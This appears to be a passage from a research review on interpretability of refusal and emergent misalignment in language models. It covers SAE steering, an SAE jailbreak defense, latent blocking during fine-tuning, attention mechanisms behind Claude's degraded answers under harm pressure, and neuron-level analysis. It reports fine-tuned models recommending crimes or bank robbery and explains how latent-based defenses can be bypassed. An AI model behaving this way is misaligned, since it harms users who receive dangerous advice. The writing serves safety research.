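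This redundancy is a form of interaction, as it is with attention heads that can replace each other. Suppose latent b is inactive unless latent a is removed, and then produces the refusal in its place. Removing either one alone leaves the refusal unchanged, but removing both ends it, so the whole joint effect is an interaction of order two. Single removals can also look harmless if the latents' effects simply add up and the model refuses whenever the total passes a cutoff, but that can't explain why b becomes active when a is removed.

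Some of the latents that switch on may not be backups. In Llama, 74% of them became active on chat-template tokens, nearly always on the marker that starts the text. Activations at that position are often abnormally large, and Yeo and colleagues excluded it from their analysis because they found it uninformative. Prakash and colleagues strengthened the latents at that position during harmless requests. Gemma then called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher strengths it refused to discuss meditation. Llama only repeated the word "no". Therefore, at least some of the latents in Gemma promote refusal by themselves.

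The same study offers weaker evidence for interactions between particular pairs of latents. Prakash and colleagues found additional latents by training a model to classify prompts as harmful or benign from a weighted sum of latents plus a term for every pair. With the new latents, the outcome changed on 31% of requests in Gemma and 57% in Llama, slightly less than before. The researchers attribute the drop to leaving out the redundant latents. The active latents alone had changed the outcome on 12% of requests in Gemma and 43% in Llama, so the additional latents apparently recovered part of the loss.

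In Llama, latents selected by a linear probe changed the outcome on only 101 requests, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But the pairwise model's pair terms aren't the only difference between the two selection methods. The researchers ranked latents from the linear probe by the probe's weights, but ranked latents from the pairwise model by similarity to latents they already knew to be important. The pairwise model also learned to recognize harmful prompts, not to predict refusals, so its pair terms don't measure interactions in refusal.

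The counts also depend on which sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used. Prakash and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained from different random starts share only about 30% of their latents.

### What steering costs, and sparse latents as a defense

If refusal latents affected only refusal, developers could strengthen them without making the model worse at anything else. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried strengthening one in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, by holding it at a high value throughout the model's response. The table shows the results in percent. The prompts come from the WildGuard collection, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K tests school math.

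| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so the lower scores reflect worse answers. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so a drop to 36% is severe. With a system prompt advising it to consider safety instead, the model refused fewer unsafe prompts (69.5%), but both benchmark scores stayed almost unchanged.

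O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general abilities. A more mundane explanation is that holding a latent at a high value on every token pushes the activations outside the range the later layers can handle. If the second explanation is right, smaller changes spread over better-chosen latents might avoid the loss of general ability, but if the first is right, even the most careful steering would not.

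*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. The researchers compared how latents respond to the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, and selected those that changed consistently. When the model is in use, their defense shifts these latents back toward their values on the plain request. They tested it on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, against 13 kinds of jailbreak.

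Steering the selected latents gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on all four models than ordinary steering, which shifts the whole activation. The advantage was particularly clear for jailbreaks unlike the five used to select the latents. In three of the models, MMLU scores hardly fell even when safety improved a lot. The main drawback was that the models got worse at following instructions, roughly in step with the gain in safety. Latent adversarial training, which changes the model's weights, reached higher peak safety on three of the models, but developers can't adjust its strength afterwards.

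Good protection often required tens to hundreds of latents, and Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts did poorly because they used only a handful. But an SAE's decoder only adds up directions, so shifting a fixed set of latents by fixed amounts is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. Ordinary steering also adds a single vector, so the benefit must come from finding a better direction. In terms of the two hypotheses, the defense is additive but not very sparse.

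### Influencing refusal and accounting for all of it

A set of latents influences refusal if changing the latents changes how often the model refuses. The set is complete if, once its values are fixed, no other change in the activations affects refusal. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their latents influence refusal. They point out that other features may also control it, and they leave open whether features produce refusal separately or by interacting.

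Adding or removing a feature tests its influence on a behavior, but testing whether it fully controls the behavior requires holding it fixed and varying everything else. Arditi and colleagues' comparison of system prompts happens to do this for Llama-2, and shows that the refusal direction influences refusal but does not fully control it. More generally, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behavior can return while the targeted latents stay fixed, mostly through the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained.

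A defense that monitors or adjusts a list of latents can therefore pass its tests and still leave other ways to bypass refusal. But an incomplete list isn't evidence that latents interact, since a short list would also miss most of the effect if many latents each made a small contribution that simply added up.

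## What changes inside a model when fine-tuning makes it misaligned

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to teach it one narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

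*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A simple explanation would be that all these subjects share a few features, and that fine-tuning on any one subject strengthens those features.

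### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning suits this question because the two versions are nearly identical. Researchers can run both on the same prompts, and any latent that activates the same way in both is unlikely to explain the new behavior. Brief fine-tuning also changes the activations little enough that researchers can use one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for both versions.

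Some of the changes come from the subject or format of the training data and are unrelated to misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, then compared the two to cancel out the changes they shared. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that a fixed SAE can show existing latents becoming stronger or weaker but has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates.

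### Ten latents in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before any chat training. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity increased from the original model to the misaligned versions. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the greatest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects at that limit.

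Strengthening these latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues call the most influential one the "toxic persona" latent. It activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several others activate on sarcasm.

The change in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among those trained on synthetic advice and code. Activation also rose in a model whose training data was only 5% bad and in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, though both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. However, some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave a mixture of incoherent and misaligned answers without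 much activity in this latent, which Wang and colleagues think is a different effect.

The ten latents have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while strengthening a satire latent produced such errors. No single latent reproduced the pattern of bad behavior in any of the fine-tuned models. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore seems to involve several latents, but steering them one at a time can't show whether their effects add.

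### Which latents shift, and which of them matter

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models, using harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 7% and 27% of latents had a nonzero shift in activity after harmful or harmless fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Because this range includes the effects of harmless training, and almost any latent active on the test prompts will have a slightly different average after fine-tuning, it doesn't measure the share of latents involved in misalignment.

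Most of the 200 latents that rose furthest and the 200 that fell furthest had no obvious connection to safety. Many dealt with the structure of a conversation or with particular tokens. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

Vetter and colleagues used the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model, then strengthened each one in a model that had received only harmless fine-tuning. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned answers under steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

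| Model | Latents steered | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Randomly chosen latents from the same lists of 200 almost never had this effect, so disturbing the model does not generally produce it. But the size of a latent's shift did not predict how much misalignment it caused. Many large shifts are probably side effects of the training.

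Steering in the other direction shows how much misalignment remains after suppression. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from three fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B. The "harmful jailbreak persona" latent produced the 62.1% reported above.

| Intervention | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| Weakening "harmful jailbreak persona" | 5.4 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
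| Weakening "AI colonization briefing" | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7.1 |

The latent that was best at causing misalignment wasn't the best at removing it. Strengthening latents whose activation had fallen also reduced misalignment. In the medical version of Llama, strengthening a latent for the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, and in Gemma 2, strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced them from 27.5% to 1.3%.

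Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful latents, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic commentary. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on them did, at rates of up to 10.8%. One interpretation they offer is that the personas form during the original training and fine-tuning attaches them to the assistant.

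### Blocking latents during training

If a few latents cause emergent misalignment, keeping them from changing during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared the original model with one fine-tuned on wrong financial advice, and selected the 250 latents at layer 20 (of 32) whose activations rose most and the 250 whose activations fell most. They then ran steering tests much like OpenAI's and kept 20 latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one.

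They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. With z for a latent's strength in the model being trained and z₀ for its strength in a frozen copy of the original,

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over tokens of [ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² ],

where the first sum covers latents that rise with misalignment and the second covers latents that fall. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction. The number λ sets its weight.

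Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with the penalty at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the same 20 latents while training on six kinds of bad advice or code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4%. Since the training task was to give bad advice or code, the model kept most of the narrow behavior, and the penalty largely prevented it from spreading.

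Penalizing 20 random latents didn't help, and penalizing the 20 with the largest shifts helped only partly. As the number of blocked latents increased from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. Blocking only the three latents added between 10 and 13 did little, so those three alone didn't cause the drop. Redundancy among the latents could explain it, but so could separate effects that simply add up, because the judge counts an answer as misaligned only above a certain severity.

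Misalignment returned when training continued, climbing back to about 32% after two passes through the data with λ at 3,000. The penalty stayed near zero, so the blocked latents had not come back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether the layers after layer 20 had learned to produce the behavior without those latents, but freezing those layers didn't prevent its return. When they replaced the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's, misaligned answers disappeared even though the later layers kept their new weights, so the signal must already be present at layer 20.

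A new search at that layer found 20 other latents that could influence misalignment, with average steering scores about 60% as high as those of the original 20. Blocking a set of 100 latents, including some from this search, kept misalignment lower during long training. Misalignment therefore most likely still emerges through other latents in the same layer, or through directions the SAE doesn't capture. Every training step reinforces bad advice, so training keeps pushing the model toward these alternatives.

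### Causes or a summary of a broader change

The persona latents might cause emergent misalignment, or they might mainly summarize a change spread over much of the model. Wang and colleagues have a good argument that they are a cause. Strengthening only the toxic persona latent in the original GPT-4o made the wrong answers in the advice datasets more probable. Fine-tuning on those datasets would therefore tend to strengthen the latent, which would also strengthen the persona's other behaviors.

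*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning weakens directions that keep the model safe across many subjects. The drop in refusal and assistant-identity latents fits this account. But Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused about as much emergent misalignment in the safety-trained GPT-4o as in a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Losing refusal training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though fine-tuning could still weaken other features of a helpful assistant.

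The large reductions from steering don't measure how much each latent contributes to misalignment. In Gemma 2, weakening one latent brought misalignment in the medical version close to 1%, and strengthening a different one brought it to 1.3%. Each change removed about 95% of the misalignment, but two separate contributions can't both be 95% of the total. Steering can push a latent far beyond the shift that fine-tuning caused, so a strong enough push along either direction may outweigh everything else. To measure a latent's share, researchers would have to return it exactly to its value before fine-tuning and record the change in the log-odds of a misaligned answer. Doing this for latents separately and together would also show whether their shares are additive.

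In Nadaf's results, the share of misalignment that a subspace appears to account for depends heavily on when it is removed. Nadaf used the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B to extract a small subspace that distinguishes reckless from careful speakers saying the same words. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing it only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to develop in this model but seems to account for only part of it afterwards, although removal after fine-tuning may simply be a weaker intervention. Removal during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained to give, which BLOCK-EM did not.

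On this evidence, a few latents can produce or suppress emergent misalignment, and they probably help it form. Like refusal latents, they influence the behavior but don't fully account for it.

### Whether different fine-tunes share one direction

A 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models, defined as the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Most cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice changed the activations of one model. The changes had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

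*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for shared components in three fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter model, one for each of the same three subjects. It ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Restoring the original outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, so about a quarter to three fifths of the misalignment remained. The test used only nine prompts, and all three directions came from answers written by the medical model, which may make the fine-tunes look more alike than they are.

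All this evidence for sharing comes from similar datasets, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also compared directions across formats. In the table, "as code" means the same content rewritten as programming tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
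| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Fine-tunes probably don't all share a single misalignment direction. But two directions with a low cosine can still share a feature, because each direction is a difference between two averages and includes everything that changed. Suppose two directions contain the same persona feature at strength 1, plus unrelated parts of length 3 that are perpendicular to the feature and to each other. Their cosine is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. This could explain why the toxic persona latent rises after training on either code or advice even though the overall directions differ.

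The results of a removal test are harder to reconcile with a shared direction. In Olmo trained on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised them to 15.3%. If removing the code direction lowers misalignment in the code-trained model, then it has opposite effects in the two models, which a difference in scale could not explain. Removing random directions for comparison would help rule out general damage to the model.

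Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on prompts that resemble its training data. The correlation between the harmfulness of answers and the prompts' distance from the training data averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was close to zero for the original models, so fine-tuning adds more misalignment to some prompts than to others. Open-endedness may explain part of the pattern for the advice datasets, because open-ended prompts lie closer to them, but it doesn't explain the pattern for insecure code.

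Nadaf's mixed-training experiment comes closest to directly testing whether the effects of separate fine-tunes add up. He trained on bad data from four subjects together, then on each subject alone, using the same amount of that subject's data as in the mixture. He measured how much the log-probability of misaligned answers rose. The mixture raised it by 128 nats (units of natural log-probability). Three of the four subjects each raised it by more than 115 nats, so the sum of the separate effects is far larger than the joint effect. Much of this overlap isn't specific to misalignment, since a mixture of harmless data also raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115 nats.

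## Tracing the computation: products inside attention and neurons

Steering and fine-tuning experiments change a model and record the effect on its output. Mechanism tracing follows the computation and can show where two features combine. In a transformer, the residual stream only adds, so apart from a step that rescales each activation, features have to combine in attention heads or MLP neurons. In many current models, both multiply values computed from their inputs.

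### Where a transformer multiplies

An attention head controls how much information one token position takes from each of the others. From the activation x at the reading position, the head computes a short list of numbers, the query. From the activation y at each position it could read, it computes another list, the key. The attention score is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where W_Q and W_K are fixed tables of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Each position's share is proportional to e raised to its score.

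Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rewrite this score in terms of features. If x contains features with strengths aᵢ and y contains features with strengths bⱼ, then, leaving aside constant offsets and reconstruction error,

score = Σ aᵢbⱼMᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of a query feature i and a key feature j,

where Mᵢⱼ is a number that depends on the head's weights and the two features' directions. The score is a sum, but each of its terms is a product of two features' strengths. First-order terms arise only when one side contributes its constant offset.

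Suppose an attention head has to find the right answer to a two-choice question (the numbers here are invented). The query has a "need an answer" feature at strength 1, and the right answer's key has a "correct answer" feature at strength 1. This pair of features has a weight of +4. The pair made up of a "refuse" feature in the query and a "harm" feature in the key has a weight of −5, and all other pairs have a weight of zero.

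| Refuse (query) | Harm (right answer) | Harm (wrong answer) | Score, right | Score, wrong | Attention to right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 | 98% |

Neither "refuse" nor "harm" has any effect without the other. In the last row, "harm" is equally strong on both answers, so both scores drop by 5 and the shares don't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

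Many recent models also multiply inside their neurons. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, the gate and the up reading, and computes

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The neuron multiplies SiLU of its gate reading by its up reading to get its activation, then adds the activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Suppose the gate reading is 4 when the request mentions a weapon and 0 otherwise, and the up reading is 1 when the user asks for instructions and 0 otherwise. The activation is 3.93 if both are true and zero in the other three cases. If the gate reading is −4, an up reading of 1 produces an activation of only −0.07. If the gate reading is 4 and the up reading is −1, the activation is −3.93, so the neuron subtracts 3.93w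 from the residual stream.

A SwiGLU neuron with its gate open is approximately a product of two weighted sums. Lee and Kondor's polynomial probes express interactions in this same rank-one form. A behavior that depends on a second-order step can still be sparse, because one neuron or one pair of features may be enough to produce it. A neuron in a later layer that multiplies the outputs of two such neurons computes a fourth-order function of the original features, although each step multiplies only two quantities.

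In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that attention products are simple in practice. They split the joint space of queries and keys into interpretable low-rank components and found that attention scores are high when query and key features align within these components.

### Harm pressure in multiple-choice questions

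A safety behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku involves such a product. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

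One of three explanations the researchers considered was that the harmful context changes which answer the model takes to be true. They tested this with a "correct answer" feature that normally activates on the right choice. The feature was weaker in the harmful context, but it was still stronger on the right answer than on the wrong one for 93% of the questions, so the model usually still represented which answer was true.

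Certain attention heads normally retrieve the answer by matching a "need a multiple-choice answer" feature in the query with the "correct answer" feature in the key. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended more to the wrong answer, so the problem arises in the attention step. If a late layer were swapping the right answer for the wrong one after retrieval, the heads would still attend mainly to the right answer.

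The remaining explanation was interference from refusal features. One query feature stood out, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect". It is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Its interaction with harm-detection features in the key was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in one of these heads. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The refusal feature therefore turns attention away from text that the model has marked as harmful, not from correct answers as such. Under harm pressure, that text can include the right answer.

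Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Changing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that it works through attention. The score of 48.1% also fits this account, because a model whose attention is nearly balanced between two answers would score about 50%, while one that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero.

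Steering one feature recovered 44.9 of the 51.9 percentage points of lost accuracy, or 87%, but this is weak evidence of how much of the effect is additive. In the invented example, removing either "refuse" or "harm" restores all the lost attention, even though the whole loss comes from the pair. If the analyst counts the pair as a single term, the attention score is a plain sum again, with one positive term for finding the answer and one negative term for avoiding harm. The study doesn't measure how much of the change in accuracy these two terms explain.

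As with the persona latents, steering may also push the feature past its normal value. In the example, a "refuse" strength of −1 raises the right answer's score from −1 to 9, well above its normal 4, because the strength is multiplied by a negative weight. Part of the recovery to 93% could come from this extra push.

On the key side of the interaction, weakening the harm-detection feature on the right answer didn't consistently restore accuracy, though it would in the example. Strengthening the feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but this required steering at more and earlier layers. That increase fits the last row of the table, where equal harm on both answers cancels out. The researchers suggest that harm detection is spread over several features and layers, so weakening one feature leaves the others in place. They also found that the part of the activation their dictionary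 fails to reproduce interacts with the refusal feature in ways they haven't explained.

Weakening the refusal feature and all the harm features together would test this account. If the product is responsible, weakening both should change the log-odds of the right answer by about as much as weakening either the refusal feature or the harm features alone, not by the sum of those two effects.

The same refusal feature seems to operate in other settings. The researchers found that it also interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, which often precedes advice to see a doctor. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. The base model, which had no chat training, scored 100% on the 129 questions even with the harmful sentences, so later training must have either created the mechanism or connected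 an existing one to this kind of prompt.

### What circuit tracing leaves out

Anthropic's earlier tracing method, which produced the account of the bomb request at the start, could not have found this mechanism. It represents the computation on one prompt as an attribution graph, in which nodes are features and edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. To make the edges simple, it replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, a trained network of sparse features, and freezes the attention patterns. Freezing means running the model once, recording how much each head attended to each position, and treating those values as constants.

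When attention is frozen, a head only copies a fixed fraction of what it reads, so contributions between features add by construction. An additive graph is therefore not evidence that the model is additive. In the invented example, the graph would show that the head took 27% of its input from the right answer, but not that "refuse" and "harm" together had reduced that share from 98%.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model had attended to that word. Breaking the attention scores into pairs of features showed that the heads attended to "Sally" both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppressing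 the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys made the model predict generic aunt names.

In a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the attention score is roughly a sum of at least two separate products. One is between a "Mary" feature in the query and a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key. Another is between the aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, are weak. Kamath and colleagues describe this account as an oversimplification of a longer list.

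Kamath and colleagues had to steer between 3% and 10% of the heads to change the model's answer, because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can thus make a mechanism seem to involve fewer heads than it does.

The newer method explains the attention scores but not the competition between positions. Researchers still have to check by hand whether a head attends to one word because something suppressed its attention to another, as with harm pressure. The method also depends on SAEs, and whatever they fail to reproduce enters the graph as error nodes, which can influence the output but have no description. Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream at every layer because the alternatives accumulated so much more error that error nodes dominated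 the graph. However, this choice makes contributions through the MLP layers nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt used to compute it.

### The case for neurons as units

Using the model's own neurons would avoid reconstruction error in the MLP layers, because each layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things, a pattern they usually attributed to superposition. In late 2026, several of them argued that this was a mistake.

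Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the broadest argument in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

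Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. He also reexamined the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and now reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons across which a car feature seemed to be spread.

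Cammarata notes that his percentages depend on an analyst's judgment about which activations are weak enough to ignore and what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. He treats the 90% figure as a rough guide.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

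AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so a description that captured only the general topic could do well. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description was a harder test. The simulation reversed 73% of the damage done by removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that any simulation could have reversed. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

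Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", but an automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector, as in the −3.93 case above.

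In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Because this is a share of cases rather than of neurons, a neuron that adds one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others could go uncounted. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a model's answer to a factual question usually required altering many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

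Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret neurons' outputs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each number in an activation changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many token positions. According to Anthropic, noise from some positions corrupts the average, and an improved version of the lens reduces that noise. Both versions apply a single linear map at each layer, so they can show what a neuron's output usually means, but not that later layers use it differently in different contexts.

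All this work supports distinguishing sums from interactions. Within a layer, neuron outputs add exactly. Interactions occur inside each neuron, where the gate multiplies the up reading, and again when later neurons and attention heads take the total as input. A short description of every neuron would make these interactions easier to list but would not remove them.

### Objections to the neuron evidence

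A small share of a model's neurons can still be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it must keep about twenty times as many.

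| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token, smallest model | Neurons needed per token, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out part of the model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, or 7.8%, but left unchanged a shared expert that is always on. inneratom-ai calculated that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is counted. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts, though this may not be true of the model Goodfire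 tested.

These counts make it hard to check a whole model. The 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs on one token form about 41 billion pairs. Explaining a single behavior is less difficult, because it may use only a few of the neurons needed to predict text in general. Earlier work at the research lab Transluce, which inneratom-ai credits, found that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model's computation.

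An average over ordinary text could also hide failures on the prompts that matter for safety. If jailbreaks are rare in the test data, pruning could badly damage the model's response to them while hardly changing the average loss. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests a simple test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

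Some of the disagreement is about what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers call a unit monosemantic, or single in meaning, on different grounds. The unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play one causal role. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron has one effect on the output but responds to texts that seem unrelated, so it is monosemantic by its causal role but apparently not by its inputs.

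None of these criteria requires a neuron's effect to be independent of other neurons. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's modes by its interactions with other components, so even a neuron with a short description may do different things depending on what else is active.

### Neurons as detectors and steering tools

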